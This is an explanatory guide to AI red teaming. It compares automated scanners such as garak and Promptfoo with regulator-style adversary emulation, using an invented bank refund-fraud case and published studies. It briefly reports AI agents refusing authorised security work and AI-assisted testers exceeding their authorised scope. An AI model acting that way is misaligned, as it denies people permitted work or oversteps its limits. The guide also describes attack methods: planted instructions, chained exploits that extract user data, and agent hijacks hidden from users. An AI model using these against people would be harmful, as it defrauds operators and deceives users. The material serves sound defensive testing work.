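Missed successes that leave no trace in the payment records are harder to find. The checker can read a random 100 of the 960 unflagged conversations. Two missed successes in that sample would suggest about 19 among all 960, more than the 17 confirmed from the flags, but an estimate from such a small sample has a wide margin of error.

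Finally, the checker groups the confirmed successes by cause. If 12 of the 17 came from variants of one template, one weakness may account for most of the bank's score. The bank should repair the refund fault first, even though it produced only three of the successes.

The reading alone takes nearly seven hours, at five minutes for each flagged conversation and two for each of the others. A provider that charges for "expert-validated" results should have notes from that reading.

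### Framework labels and strategy counts

Scanners commonly group their results under a published list of major risks, such as the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, which includes prompt injection. In garak, whoever writes a probe also tags it for such lists, as garak's *Writing a Probe* explains. The tags help a buyer find the results for a particular risk and see which risks have none. But sorting the same attempts under a second list adds no testing, and a good result under "prompt injection" means only that the attempts with that tag failed. Promptfoo's default configuration may include five attempts for a given type of weakness, before any variation.

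Unless the user selects specific frameworks, Promptfoo's reports show every one it supports, including the EU's AI Act and data protection regulation, the ISO 42001 standard for managing AI, and a set of US defence ethics principles. A page headed "EU AI Act" may therefore appear only because nobody changed the default setting. It does not show that the bank complies with the Act, much of which concerns matters that no prompt can test, such as record-keeping.

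Sellers also compete on numbers. The makers of Augustus, another scanner, publish a table that lists more than 210 probes for Augustus, more than 160 for garak, and 119 plugins and 36 strategies for Promptfoo. garak has since passed 190 probes. These totals show roughly how much material a tool contains, and a growing total suggests that somebody maintains the tool. But they are a poor basis for comparison because each developer decides what counts as one probe. Developers also borrow from each other's tools. Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* describes a family of PyRIT tests inspired by garak.

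A list of strategies can look more varied than it is. Promptfoo's current list has 33 entries. Twelve put the same request into another format, such as Morse code, Pig Latin, an image or an audio file, and another sends the original attack unchanged. The list also includes sophisticated methods that plan over many turns, but a provider that runs only the simple ones can still truthfully advertise all 33. Prompt counts can also overstate variety. In the 2024 comparison, one of garak's four attack groups contained 2,852 of its 3,947 prompts.

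Brokman and colleagues suggest a stricter standard. A scanner would count as a test for a type of weakness only if its judge met a set accuracy for that type, no matter how many prompts the scanner sent.

Overall scores need the same caution. garak grades a target partly by comparing it with a set of recent models, and garak's *Calibration* notes that a target can rank well but do badly in absolute terms if the other models also did badly. garak's *FAQ* answers "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity, and explains that scores from different probes cannot be meaningfully compared.

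Every garak run also produces a file that is more useful to an auditor. It contains the model's settings, all the prompts and replies, and the score for each reply. A buyer can use it to repeat most of the checks in the bank example or to have a different judge score the old replies, neither of which is possible with a PDF of percentages.

### What a scan does well

Scans work well for regression testing, or repeating earlier tests after a change to see whether it broke anything that used to work. Any change to the bank's assistant could reopen an old weakness. Promptfoo's "retry" strategy adds previously failed tests to the next run, and users can label each run with the software version to help trace a new failure to the change that caused it. Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, a guide for people who build AI agents, also recommends keeping successful attacks as a regression suite.

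The comparison works only if the rest of the test stays the same. A provider that generates new attacks each month should also rerun a saved set, because a better score could otherwise come from weaker attacks. If it changes the judge, it should rescore the previous month's replies with the new one.

The bank can also use scans to compare options before committing to one. It could run the same attacks on two candidate models, or on one model with and without a filter, and look at the cases where the results differ. It should repeat the comparison on legitimate customers' questions, since a filter that blocks everything would pass any scan.

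Automated scans are cheap enough to run often. In the study by Erez and colleagues, a full garak scan cost roughly $15 in model fees, and using a language-model judge throughout added $5.25. The bank can therefore check for well-known attacks after every update, in several languages if its customers use them. When a human tester finds a new way to extract a refund, the bank can add that attack to the saved set and rerun it after each later change to check that the fix still works.

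## How adversary emulation is carried out on an AI system

An adversary emulation starts with research into who might attack the organisation, whereas an AI scan starts from a collection of attacks. The testers choose their methods only after they have settled on an attacker and a goal. Financial regulators have described this procedure in detail for banks' computer systems in general, and although they didn't write it for AI, most of it applies to AI systems too.

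British regulators have run a testing scheme called CBEST since 2014, and the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains it to participating firms. TIBER-EU is the European Union's equivalent. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires certain financial firms to carry out such tests. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which follow TIBER-EU's method and structure.

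### Who takes part, who knows and how long it takes

A small control team inside the bank manages the test. Normally, nobody else at the bank knows about it except top management. The defenders, whom testers call the blue team, find out only after the attack phase ends, because they would be more alert than usual if they expected a test. Defenders who believe a real attack is under way might shut down a payment system, so the control team must hear of every detection and keep the response from escalating. The Bank of England advises firms to choose the control team from the top of the chain through which staff report security incidents.

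An outside company supplies the threat intelligence. Under the EU rules, the bank can use its own employees as testers, but it must bring in outside testers every three tests. One company may supply both the intelligence and the testers if it keeps the two groups of staff apart. An outside attack team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each.

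The regulator approves the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan, and follows progress every week. In Britain, the providers must also tell the regulator if they suspect the firm of rigging the test, for example by warning the defenders or pressing for a favourable report. A company that hires an AI red team privately has nobody in this role unless it appoints someone, perhaps from internal audit.

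The Bank of England's indicative timetable for a CBEST project allows about 34 weeks, or just under eight months, with 6 weeks for setup, 10 for threat intelligence, 14 for testing and 4 for closure. Projects tend to overrun it, taking 9 to 12 months on average. The EU rules require at least 12 weeks of active attack. These periods suit tests of whole institutions. A company could go through the same stages in much less time if it emulated one kind of attacker against one assistant.

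The table follows the EU rules, except for the retest, which they do not provide for.

| Stage | Who does the work | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Control team | List of business functions and systems, with reasons for leaving any out |
| Threat intelligence | Intelligence provider | Report on what an outsider can learn about the organisation and who might attack it |
| Attacker profile | Intelligence provider | Each attacker's motive, likely targets and usual methods, with at least three scenarios |
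| Objective | Control team and testers | Named targets, known as flags |
| Rules of engagement | Testers and control team | Permitted and forbidden methods, risk controls and lines of communication |
| Attack plan | Testers | Expected path for each scenario, schedule, and help available if the testers get stuck |
| Execution | Testers | Weekly updates, then a report on the paths and methods that worked and failed |
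| Detection and response | Defenders | Their own report, with log entries matched to each attack step |
| Joint review | Testers and defenders | Replay of the attack and a list of lessons |
| Repair and retest | The organisation, then testers | Repair plan with causes, priorities and people responsible; retest results |

An auditor can ask for these documents by name. A provider that has only run a scan will struggle to produce most of them. A determined provider could write them afterwards, so the dates on the drafts and approvals matter.

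### From intelligence to an objective

The intelligence provider begins by looking at the organisation as an attacker would. Under the EU rules, it searches for employees' leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the organisation's, revealing posts by staff and information for sale on criminal markets. It then works out who would use such material and how. In a CBEST test, the organisation also gives the provider an overview of the systems in scope and details of recent attacks. Real attackers may have months to prepare and can break the law to learn about a network, so this help partly offsets the provider's disadvantage.

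In this invented example, the bank orders an emulation of a fraudster who wants refunds from its support assistant. The provider finds its best evidence in the bank's fraud records, which describe small groups that open genuine accounts and claim refunds with forged receipts. It also finds customers on a public forum comparing which claims the assistant accepts, and a working password for the refund tool in code that a contractor put online.

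Under CBEST, a provider that finds a serious weakness during its research must report it at once, and the firm may fix it before the test. For example, if the provider finds an exposed password, the firm can change it. The testers can later simulate an attacker who found the password before the change, so the early report does not put them at a disadvantage.

The provider then writes the profile, which describes the attackers as two or three people who want money. They hold a few genuine accounts, can forge a receipt, and know no more about language models than anyone can read online. They have no accomplice inside the bank and will spend a few weeks and a few thousand dollars. The provider should cite the evidence for each statement so the bank can tell which ones come from fraud records and which are guesses.

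This profile excludes many attacks that researchers study. For example, the fraudsters cannot see the model's internal numbers, so they cannot use methods that calculate an input from them. They probably don't need these methods. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team, reports that basic techniques often work just as well, and sometimes better.

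Bullwinkel and colleagues also advise testers to start from a potential harm and work backwards to the attacks that could cause it. For the bank, the harm is lost money. The flag is therefore at least $300 in refunds for ineligible purchases, paid to cards that the testers control before the bank freezes the accounts. The payment records can show whether the testers reached it; the assistant's agreement that a refund is due is not enough.

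The Bank of England wants anyone to be able to trace each step of the attack plan back to a scenario in the intelligence report and to a system in the scope, which it calls a "golden thread". A buyer can check for this by picking any attack from the final report and asking which statement in the attacker's profile led to it.

### Rules of engagement and the attack plan

Under the EU rules, the test plan sets limits on the testers, including ethical limits on deceiving employees. The bank lets the testers use their own accounts, forge receipts from invented shops and telephone the support desk. They may not use real customers' accounts or threaten anyone. Total refunds may not exceed $1,000, and the testers return the money. They must stop if another customer's data appears in a conversation, and the control team can halt the test at any time.

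The rules also need to cover cleanup. The EU rules require testers to remove any malicious software they installed and delete the passwords they obtained. On an AI system, testers should also remove any documents and false memories they planted, which could otherwise affect the assistant's answers to real customers long after the test.

If another company runs the model behind the assistant, the bank should get that company's permission too. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) notes that leading AI companies' usage policies often give no protection to good-faith security research. If the company mistook the testers for criminals, it might suspend the bank's access, which would take the assistant offline.

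With the rules agreed, the testers set out their path.

| Step | What the testers try | Evidence of success | Help if they get stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get in | Open accounts and build up a history of small purchases | Three working accounts | The bank supplies an account after one week |
| Learn the rules | Find out when the bank refunds without a full check | A list of exceptions that matches the internal policy | The bank hands over the policy after two weeks |
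| Get paid | Submit false claims through the chat and the upload page | A refund in the payment records | None |
| Get round a refusal | Take refused claims to the support desk, where staff see the assistant's summary | An employee approves the refund | None |
| Repeat | Spread claims over several accounts | $300 paid before a freeze | None |

Regulators call help given to testers, such as a supplied account, a leg-up. It lets a short test reach the later defences even if an early one holds, as an attacker with more time might. Without leg-ups, testers might spend all their weeks on the identity check and never try the refund tool. Testers must record every leg-up, because the result no longer shows that an attacker could have passed that step alone. A report that left out the supplied account would overstate the danger.

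### Carrying out the attack

Under the financial schemes, testers work on live systems. A copy of the assistant would be safer to test, but the testers would learn little about detection because the bank's fraud analysts don't monitor it. They therefore make small claims for real money on the live service.

The testers work for six weeks. Two accounts pass the identity check, and the bank supplies the third. Within days, by asking the assistant questions a customer might ask, the testers learn that it pays claims under $50 when shown a receipt. They try receipts with hidden instructions for the model, and the assistant ignores the instructions on all 12 attempts. Then they upload a plain forgery with no hidden instructions. The assistant reads the shop's name, the date and the amount, finds that they match the claim, and pays $45. It cannot check with the shop whether the receipt is genuine.

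The refund tool pays only the card used for the purchase, which here belongs to the attackers. After seven refunds, they have $315 and have reached the flag.

An AI scan could easily have missed this. The message that worked contains nothing hostile, and the reply is a polite confirmation that a judge would pass unless somebody had told it the receipt was false. Someone could write a scan for forged receipts once the problem was known, but the testers found the problem because they were imitating people who forge receipts.

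Microsoft's operations include other attacks that cross between the model and the software around it. In one, the team combined three steps that would each have done little damage alone. It used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions, planted instructions that made the system write a script to run those functions, and then ran the script to extract users' private data.

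In another case, a video-processing service that used generative AI relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. The testers found that an attacker could upload a specially built file and make the service fetch information from inside the company's network, without having to trick a model. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. Neither a library of prompts nor a team that knew only about language models would have uncovered this flaw. The bank's upload page also has to open files from strangers, so it deserves the same kind of check.

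Testers can automate parts of this work without turning it into a scan. Bullwinkel and colleagues use PyRIT for the repetitive tasks, but people still choose the objective and design the attack on the whole system. Specialists judge replies on subjects such as medicine, where a language model is less reliable.

### What the defenders noticed

Detection is reported separately because a blocked attack and an unnoticed one require different fixes. Under the EU rules, the defenders go through the testers' account step by step and list what they detected, with log entries as evidence. They also say why they think the attack succeeded. In CBEST, the testers separately assess the firm's ability to detect and respond, partly by interviewing its security staff, and deliver the assessment within two weeks of the end of the attack.

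At the bank, the fraud software raised an alert after the fifth refund, as intended. An analyst opened it, saw that the assistant had noted the receipt as "verified", and closed the case in four minutes. The decision was reasonable given that note, but the note was wrong because the assistant had only read the receipt.

The bank can reconstruct the attack only if it kept timestamped records of the conversation, the uploaded file, the documents the assistant retrieved, each request to the refund tool and the note the analyst read. Many of these are not in an ordinary security log. If the defenders cannot match an attack step to any record, that gap is itself a finding, and the bank may have to fix its logging before it can explain how a real fraud happened.

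### Replay, repair and retest

Under the EU rules, the testers must report within four weeks after the attack and the defenders within ten. During those ten weeks, the two sides replay the attack together, action by action. They also do what the rules call purple teaming, working openly together on problems that the secret phase exposed or that the testers didn't have time to reach. In CBEST's review workshop, the testers also give an opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and money.

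Because a language model's answers vary, the two sides should review the original records first, then repeat the key step to see how often it works. The bank has a fault in its process whether the assistant pays on 9 of 10 forged receipts or on 1 of 10, but at the lower rate, a repair that seems to work on two or three tries may have changed nothing.

The replay also brings together people who would not otherwise share what they know. The bank's engineers knew that the assistant could not contact shops, but the analysts did not. The joint review leads to two repairs. The refund tool will check each claim against the shop's transaction record before paying, and the assistant's notes will separate what it checked from what the customer said.

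The EU rules then require a plan that lists, for each finding, the cause, the proposed repair, who is responsible, the expected completion date and the risk of doing nothing. The authority's final certificate records the dates, the functions tested, any functions in scope that the testers did not reach, and the documents examined. It does not certify that the firm is secure. CBEST likewise has no pass mark, and its regulators follow the repairs for 6 to 12 months or longer.

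Neither scheme, as these documents describe it, includes repeating the attack as a standard final stage, so a buyer of AI testing should write a retest into the contract. Retesting is more necessary for AI systems than for most others. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair because a fix may introduce new risks. Sinha and colleagues note that many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix, and advise treating each weakness as a class and each specific attack as an instance of it. A developer may block one attack while others in the same class still work.

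The testers at the bank would repeat the seven claims from new accounts, then try new forgeries and approach the support desk. They should also submit genuine claims. If the new check stops the fraud but also rejects claims from honest customers whose shops keep poor records, the bank has shifted its losses to those customers.

### A theft that ran through the victim's AI tool

On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Binance says the attackers had spent months getting into its systems, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026). *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. They also went through an employee's computer, according to *Binance details how a fake job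 interview led to a $6.3B crypto* (Betz, 2026).

If Binance had ordered a scan of that AI tool a month earlier, it might have shown whether hostile text could change the tool's behaviour. It would not have shown whether an employee would fall for a false recruiter, whether anyone would notice a tampered program on the employee's computer, or whether anyone would question a transfer of that size. If the attackers used the tool with an employee's own permissions, their requests may not have looked hostile, and even a tool that resisted every jailbreak would have offered little protection.

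Posing as recruiters and tampering with software are familiar methods that do not depend on AI, so a team could have planned most of such an attack from existing intelligence and added the AI tool as one more system to get through.

The case also shows the risk of testing only the ordinary software, because a conventional red team that treated the AI tool as out of scope would have left out a step that the thieves used. Without hindsight, though, a team with three months and three scenarios might have picked scenarios that left out that step too, and nobody can say that an emulation would have prevented the theft.

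### Is AI red teaming a branch of cyber red teaming?

Sinha and colleagues, most of whom work at Carnegie Mellon University, compare which stages of an engagement are reported in 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming, taken from an earlier review. All the AI papers describe an attack on an AI component. None reports the preparation stage, in which the two sides agree on goals and rules, and none reports scanning, analysing vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software. The cyber papers cover the stages better, but none describes an attack on an AI component.

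The contrast is striking, but some of it is to be expected. A paper would hardly count as AI red teaming if it did not attack an AI component, and a researcher who tests a new jailbreak on a public model has no client to agree rules with. Published papers are also a poor guide to commercial work. Microsoft's AI red team, for example, scanned the video service before it exploited the old software. The comparison gives good reason to think that the two research communities seldom learn from each other, but it does not measure how many paid engagements skip the preparation.

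The main argument does not depend on those counts. Attackers look for the easiest way in, whether through a model or a web server, so a team that tests only one of them is not imitating an attacker. Cyber red teams already have well-maintained tools, rules of engagement, methods for choosing realistic threats and procedures for disclosing flaws. They have also adapted to new technology before, including the internet and cloud computing. Sinha and colleagues propose that these teams learn from AI specialists about failures that are rare, hard to explain and sometimes impossible to patch.

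Sinha and colleagues argue that even if AI differs in kind from ordinary software, an attacker does not distinguish between flaws in the two, and components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. They reject the view that such a difference calls for separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward schemes for people who find them. Supporters of that view fear that cybersecurity's habits would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast.

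Sinha and colleagues' case is persuasive when the adversary is a refund fraudster. The successful path ran through an identity check, a model, a payment tool and an analyst's screen, and a specialist in only one of these would not have followed it to the end. The opposing view is stronger after the test, because a software flaw usually has a definite repair, whereas a bank may have to accept a model that obeys a planted instruction one time in fifty. Sinha and colleagues accept that reporting must change for such flaws, but note that cybersecurity also has flaws without a definite repair. Spectre, a family of weaknesses in computer processors, has no general fix, and the industry manages it by blocking known attacks and adding other layers of defence.

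Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, agree that AI teams should learn from cybersecurity, but admit that its methods may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically and depend so much on the people around them. They also think both fields have narrowed the idea of red teaming, which grew out of Prussian war games and later became a way for military and intelligence officers to challenge their own side's assumptions. They want it to cover an AI system's whole life, from the first proposal to retirement, and to involve lawyers, managers and subject specialists as well as engineers.

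They therefore object to treating red teaming as a contest to capture flags. The bank's flag is easier to justify than most because it represents real money. But a team trying to obtain $300 does not question whether the assistant should exist. Someone involved at the proposal stage could have asked why software that cannot check a receipt should be able to pay on one, and the answer might have prevented this fraud before there was anything to test. That kind of review is useful, but it is not adversary emulation, and providers should not sell workshops on assumptions as simulated attacks.

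### Where emulation falls short

There is little intelligence about attacks on AI. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, for example, mixes real attacks with researchers' demonstrations. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite some field evidence from a study of 100 suspected attempts to get fraudulent web pages past an AI detector, in which the attackers relied on simple tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos. This suggests that testers should try simple methods first, but the evidence dates from 2022 and involves a different kind of AI.

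The EU rules offer a reasonable way to handle the gap. Each test must include at least three scenarios, and no more than one may be based on a threat that the evidence does not yet support. A buyer could ask for the same limit. One scenario might then explore a fraud run entirely by AI agents, while the others stay close to crimes the bank has already suffered. The attacker in an AI test also doesn't have to be an AI specialist. There is plenty of intelligence on refund fraud, though not on refund fraud through chatbots.

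An emulation also covers only a few paths. The bank now knows a lot about small claims with forged receipts but very little about large claims, dishonest employees or data theft. Even CBEST leaves out some attacks, such as flooding a service with traffic until it fails, and real attackers can take more time and ignore the law. A commentator quoted by Professional Security, a trade magazine, called CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments", although 13 of them had identified 469 successful tactics, and thought they should supplement a firm's own continuous and partly automated testing. This advice applies even more to an assistant whose model may change the following month.

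Most companies cannot afford a full exercise. BAUER GROUP's *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, a set of compliance notes on the EU rules, gives a typical budget of €150,000 to €500,000. It does not explain the figures, and the company does not have to undergo such tests itself, but the figures are plausible. Three testers working full time for the minimum 12 weeks would put in 180 working days between them. At an assumed €1,000 a day, that comes to €180,000, excluding threat intelligence and the bank's own staff. The six-week test of the assistant would take the same size of team 90 working days and cost €90,000 at that rate. Such a test would not be worth the money for a business whose chatbot only answers questions about opening hours.

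Some harms occur without an attacker, so an attacker profile will not lead a team to find them. Microsoft's team therefore also imitates ordinary users. In one operation, testers held long conversations with a chatbot while posing as people in distress, including someone who had lost a relative and someone who spoke of self-harm. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss without specifying their genders, produced 50 images for each prompt, and labelled by hand who appeared in each role. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user stumbles on it than when an attacker has worked to extract it.

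The bank's assistant could fail its customers in the same way. It might refuse valid claims from people who write poor English, or give someone in debt advice that makes matters worse. No fraudster profits from either failure, so the bank has to order a separate test with ordinary customers in place of the attacker.

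## What deeper testing finds that scans miss

Advertisements for deep red teaming tend to claim that the attacks adapt to the target, the test covers the whole system, people do the work, and they spend a long time on it. These qualities do not always go together. For example, an expert who turns a list of forbidden words into prompts is running a static test by hand. A program that rewrites its attack after every refusal is automated but adaptive, and it can run for an hour or a week. A buyer who pays extra for all four qualities should know what each one adds.

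### Static or adaptive attacks

The evidence is strongest for adapting attacks to the defence being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some add instructions to the model's input, while others train the model further or filter its inputs or outputs. Most had blocked nearly every attack in their developers' own tests, which typically used fixed sets of known attacks or general attack software not adjusted to the defence.

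Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, mostly with software that proposed an attack, scored the result and revised it. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the 12 defences. One defence, which trains a model to ignore planted instructions, had let through 2% of a standard set of attacks, but the tailored attacks succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not just fooled the scoring.

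These figures show what a determined attacker can achieve, which may be far more than a typical one will attempt. The researchers used plenty of computing power. Against the filters, their software also received the filter's confidence score after each try, which a fraudster attacking the bank's assistant would not have. Inside information helps, but attacks can succeed without it. Against one defence, they succeeded 76% of the time when the software had no information about how the defence worked, and 95% when it did.

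An adaptive attacker usually makes more attempts too, so its extra successes might come from persistence alone. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by giving a language model the same number of tries with and without feedback. The model succeeded more often when it saw the target's response to each attack before writing the next than when it wrote each attack without knowing how the others had fared, most clearly when it had many tries. A scan that generates thousands of new prompts but never uses the replies is like the version without feedback.

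Fixed attacks can still be powerful if they are recent and well chosen. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long public contest that the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models acting as agents in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules in every kind of task.

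Afterwards the organisers selected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them, unchanged, against 19 models. One attempt per task broke the rules in 20% to 60% of tasks, depending on the model. For most models, about ten attempts were enough in nearly all tasks. The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the contest. A static scan that used this collection in 2025 would have been very effective.

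Such collections of attacks become less effective as developers train against them. Gray Swan held another contest in late 2025, and OpenAI later replayed the human contestants' successful attacks against its newer model GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues report that none worked, so a scan using only those attacks would have found no vulnerabilities. But when GPT-Red, a model OpenAI had trained to write attacks, wrote new ones for the same scenarios, it succeeded in just under 4% of attempts.

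That gap is much smaller than the ones Nasr and colleagues found, so adaptive testing may now add less against a well-defended model. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red's attacks, and a different attacker might do better.

Adapting within a conversation also matters. In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco's Conley and Chang (2026) tested leading commercial models with single messages and with longer exchanges, and found that the two tests ranked the models differently and exposed different failures. A bank that chose its model on single-message scores could pick one that does worse against a persistent customer in a long conversation.

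### The model or the whole system

In July 2025, a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two ordinary software flaws that it at first thought were useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer for that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

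Testers who specialize only in software might have dismissed both flaws as harmless, and a scan of the model would not have reached them. This is only one case, and OpenAI chose to publish it, but it shows how a tester can underrate a weakness by examining it in isolation.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against using its products to make biological weapons. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, some about the product's configuration. Harmful material could enter or leave by routes that did not trigger moderation, and a better-trained model would not have closed those gaps. The testers had help that no criminal would get, including internal documents and accounts that OpenAI had exempted from automatic bans, so their success does not show that a criminal could have done the same.

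Zou and colleagues report that in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while attacks planted in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the figures were 4.2% and 36.8%. Contestants chose which tasks to attack and by which route, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. Still, a provider that tests only the chat box is probably leaving out the more dangerous route.

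An agent's final message can also hide a successful attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on Gray Swan's late 2025 contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the contest's 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. Contestants managed this 8,648 times. A scanner whose judge reads only the final message would probably miss such attacks.

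Testing the whole system can also show that a model's weakness matters less than it seemed. Wallace and colleagues point out that their own tests overstate the danger from real attackers because those tests left out the protections that surround the model in OpenAI's products. Testing the model alone can therefore overstate or understate the risk.

### People or machines

Studies of this question fall into two groups that buyers should keep apart. Some compare how well people and software attack AI systems. Others examine AI-enabled testing, in which AI agents attack ordinary computer networks.

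Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, belong to the first group. They work for Dreadnode, which sells AI red-teaming tools, and analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on its public practice site, where users solve puzzles such as getting a model to reveal a secret. Each user's work on one puzzle counted as a single case. Users solved the puzzle in 69.5% of the 347 cases that involved automation and in 47.6% of the manual ones. But on some puzzles that called for creative reasoning, users who succeeded by hand did so about five times faster.

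Automation may not have caused the 22-point gap, because users who write scripts may be more skilled or determined than those who type a few prompts and leave. The researchers also inferred who had used automation from the speed and number of requests and from classifications by two language models, and they acknowledge that they probably labelled some manual work as automated. In 187 of the 347 cases, the same user had also worked by hand. A script that someone writes for one puzzle after studying it is also very different from a stock scan.

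Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that people outperformed their attack software. On a selected set of cases, the software succeeded 69% of the time, while human contestants collectively succeeded in every case. But the contest had more than 500 participants, far more than the perhaps three people a company gets when it hires a red team.

By July 2026 OpenAI reported the opposite. *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's announcement of its attack model, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%. Both attacked the older model GPT-5.1 in scenarios from Gray Swan's late 2025 contest. The conditions favoured GPT-Red, which could concentrate on one target and had trained against OpenAI's own models, whereas the contestants had divided their efforts among 13 models whose names they could not see. The general-purpose model GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to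 write an attack without trying it out, and much better when it could experiment on the target first.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut a price, order an expensive item and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. People had chosen these three goals and given GPT-Red a description of the system. Wallace and colleagues say their results do not show that GPT-Red is better than humans in every respect, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. OpenAI still uses human and outside testers, and it keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so the bank cannot use it.

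The best-known comparison for networks is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). Ten professionals and several AI agents tested a university's live network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours and counted only the first ten hours of work by their own agent, ARTEMIS. They scored each valid finding for technical difficulty and seriousness.

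| Entrant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score | Professionals beaten, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | 9 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | 9 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | 5 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | 2 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 | 0 |

According to the study's summary, ARTEMIS came second, and some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the version that came second cost $59 an hour, and almost half of the cheaper version's findings were wrong. A buyer who sees both claims in an advertisement should ask whether they refer to the same version.

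People and agents also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that required clicking through a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS could not do well. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers refused to open its page. After finding a flaw, the best professionals tended to use it to get further in, while ARTEMIS usually reported it and moved on.

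The security company HackerOne, which sells the work of human testers, cites the graphical flaw as an example of something "today's models cannot replicate". That claim is out of date, because newer agents routinely operate graphical software, as Lin and colleagues expected they would. The experiment was small, and the university's staff knew about it and let through activity they would normally have blocked, so it shows little about whether either side could have avoided detection.

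The agents in the last three rows of the table use the same model but get very different results because their harnesses differ. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory and decides what it does next. Two other agents scored nothing because they refused the task, though ARTEMIS had no refusals with the same models. If an AI-enabled test finds no weaknesses, the buyer should check that the agent actually attacked.

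Lasso Security, another vendor, studied the same effect in attacks on AI systems. *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (TechTalks, 2026) describes how five attacking models carried out 20 missions against simulated applications in finance, law, healthcare, customer support and education. The researchers sent all traffic through the same gateway and safety filters. According to *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026), they changed only the harness, keeping the models, prompts, tools and targets constant, and concluded that the harness can affect the result as much as the choice of model. A provider that says only that it uses "the latest frontier model" has therefore left out important information about its testing.

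The newest comparison, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), matched 40 testers in pairs by experience and randomly gave one of each pair an AI assistant. All had eight hours to test identical copies of a network. The assisted testers reported more valid findings and reached more of the network, but a tester without AI got the highest individual score. The assisted testers also went outside the authorised scope far more often, even though a person was in charge. Their attacks tended to follow similar paths, so three testers with the same assistant may cover less ground than you would expect from three people.

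The researchers also let the AI work alone, with the same time and instructions, and it did not get into any internal computers. They chose a fairly light model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, partly because it rarely refused authorised security work, and stronger models might have got further. In research that CyberScoop reported, Cato Networks combined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 models with its own harness and gave the agent as little human direction as possible. The agent completed whole attacks in six scenarios, sometimes within 40 minutes, and gained administrator control of the network. A complete takeover is hard to call shallow, although Cato sells security products and designed the scenarios itself.

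One run of an agent is a poor measure of what it can do. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 attacks by several small or older models on an unchanging target. One model fully succeeded in 85% of its runs. Another succeeded in 56% but took a different path in 98 of 100 runs, which makes it more useful for finding many ways in. For this reason, Yu and colleagues' single failed run and Cato's best time are both weak evidence.

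Automated testing is therefore not always shallow, though many automated products are. Apart from ARTEMIS, the agents that produced results in Lin and colleagues' study mostly reported the kind of flaw an ordinary scanner finds, and some stopped within 20 minutes. Human testing can be shallow too. The weaker professionals in that study relied on automated tools without checking the output.

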